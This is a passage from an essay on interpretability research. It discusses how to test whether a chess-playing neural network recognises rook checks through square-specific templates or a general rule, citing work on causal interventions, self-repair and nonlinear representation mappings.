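### Concepts that change together

Suppose the white king is on e1, a white queen on e4 and a black rook on e8, so the rook can take the queen. An experimenter could remove that threat by moving the queen to a safe square off the e-file, but this would also put White in check. The experimenter could not then tell which change affected the network.

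Other edits avoid the check. A black pawn on e6 would shield the queen from the rook, but it would also end the pin. A rook cannot pin a queen without attacking it, so no edit can remove the attack and keep that pin.

McGrath and colleagues acknowledged that their probes showed correlation, not causation. The best remedy they knew of was a generator that produces inputs with chosen values for each concept. Such a generator is easier to build for chess than for most subjects, because a program can test any board for the concepts. The program could collect positions with all four combinations of "in check" and "queen can be captured", matched for material, but it could not produce a combination that the rules make impossible.

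### Activations that no board would produce

The swap that gives the clearest evidence against templates has a serious weakness. It puts the network in a state that no real board would produce, where the line is represented as both clear and having a pawn on it.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily an intervention can produce activations outside a network's natural range. Suppose the natural activations for some class of inputs are pairs of numbers that fill a circle of radius *r* centred on (0, 0). One input gives (*r*, 0) and another (0, *r*). Combining the first number of the first pair with the second number of the second gives (*r*, *r*), which is *r*√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. They also measured such departures in real networks for three common intervention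 methods.

A departure from natural activations is harmless if it doesn't affect the later layers, but harmful if it activates pathways that are normally silent. The output may then agree with the hypothesis for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones. In a language model with seven billion parameters, this reduced the departures without making the intervention less accurate. In small artificial tasks, a version aimed only at the relevant directions improved results on unfamiliar inputs. They present it as a first step. Applied to check, the method would compare the edited activations with those from real boards where a rook gives check on an open file.

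### Backup components

Removing a component can have little effect because others compensate for it. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that disabling one attention layer in a language model as it recalled facts increased another layer's effect. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found this compensation to be imperfect and noisy, so researchers cannot correct for it by a fixed amount.

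If a chess network had a general detector for check and a set of backup templates, removing the detector might hardly change its moves, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the detector was unimportant. To avoid this mistake, researchers can simultaneously change all the components that carry the same information, as Lin and colleagues did with three features for one bishop's attack, although some copies may be missed. Swapping in contradictory information is often more revealing than removing a component, because the backups may respond to missing information but not to wrong information.

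### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Researchers seldom know in advance where a network stores a variable. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) searched for the right location, and later methods train a mapping that can combine many activations into one variable. A more flexible mapping is more likely to compute the variable itself instead of finding it in the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the mapping, any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, under fairly mild conditions such as each layer preserving all the information in the input. They also tested networks that could not do the task, which the proof does not cover. The task was to complete a sentence with the right one of two names, and the candidate algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appeared.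 With a flexible mapping, the algorithm fitted language models with random weights perfectly, with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%.

A perfect score for an exact check rule would therefore mean little unless the mapping was simple. Researchers usually restrict the mapping to a linear one, and in the largest of these language models, the accuracy of linear mappings followed the model's progress during training much more closely than that of nonlinear mappings. But a network might not store a variable linearly, and Sutter and colleagues admit that they cannot formally justify preferring linear mappings. Where linearity is doubtful, they suggest weighing a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

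Their results also support testing on unfamiliar inputs, because the mapping's accuracy was low when the test sentences contained none of the names used to train it. For check, researchers could train the mapping on files a to d, test it on files e to h, and repeat the procedure on a network with random weights. If the rule's variables transferred to the new files only in the trained network, the mapping would be a much less likely explanation for the result.

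### Is a complete set of templates a rule?

Even if researchers overcame these obstacles and could describe every step by which a network recognises rook checks, they might still disagree about whether to call the process a template or a rule.

One view is that once someone has listed the network's weights and what they do, calling the result a rule rather than a template adds no further prediction. A complete set of 896 templates gives the same answer as the rule on every board. A convolutional network blurs the distinction further because it applies one stored pattern of weights at every square, so the pattern resembles a template but its use across the whole board resembles a rule. Sutter and colleagues also note, from earlier research, that more than one algorithm can fit the same network. The 896 detectors and a single variable for "some rook gives check" could both describe the network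 accurately, at different levels of detail.

The opposing view is that the words describe how the calculation is organised, which affects what happens when something changes. If an exact rule uses one shared component to test whether a line is clear, damaging that component should affect checks on every file, unless backup components compensate. Damaging one template should affect only one pair of squares. A network trained without any checks on the d-file should still recognise them if it uses a shared rule, but not if it uses separate templates. KataGo had a similar problem in practice. After retraining on ring-shaped groups, it improved on familiar rings but still failed on variations.

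The second view is more convincing, but it makes the difference between a template and a rule a matter of degree. A network could have 896 detectors that each cover one pair of squares, 16 that each cover the 56 pairs along one file or rank, or a single procedure that covers all 896 pairs. The 16 detectors would be more general than templates but less general than the rule. Counting the cases each component covers is more useful than calling it a template or a rule.

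Researchers could test how much of the board each learned component covers by training several transformers on the same games, removing all checks on one file from each training set, as Mészáros and colleagues removed positions with promoted pieces. Transformers suit this test better than convolutional networks, which would automatically apply their detectors to the missing file. If a transformer failed to recognise checks only on the missing file, it would probably have learned the files separately. If it also failed on neighbouring files, its components would cover more than one file but less than the whole board.
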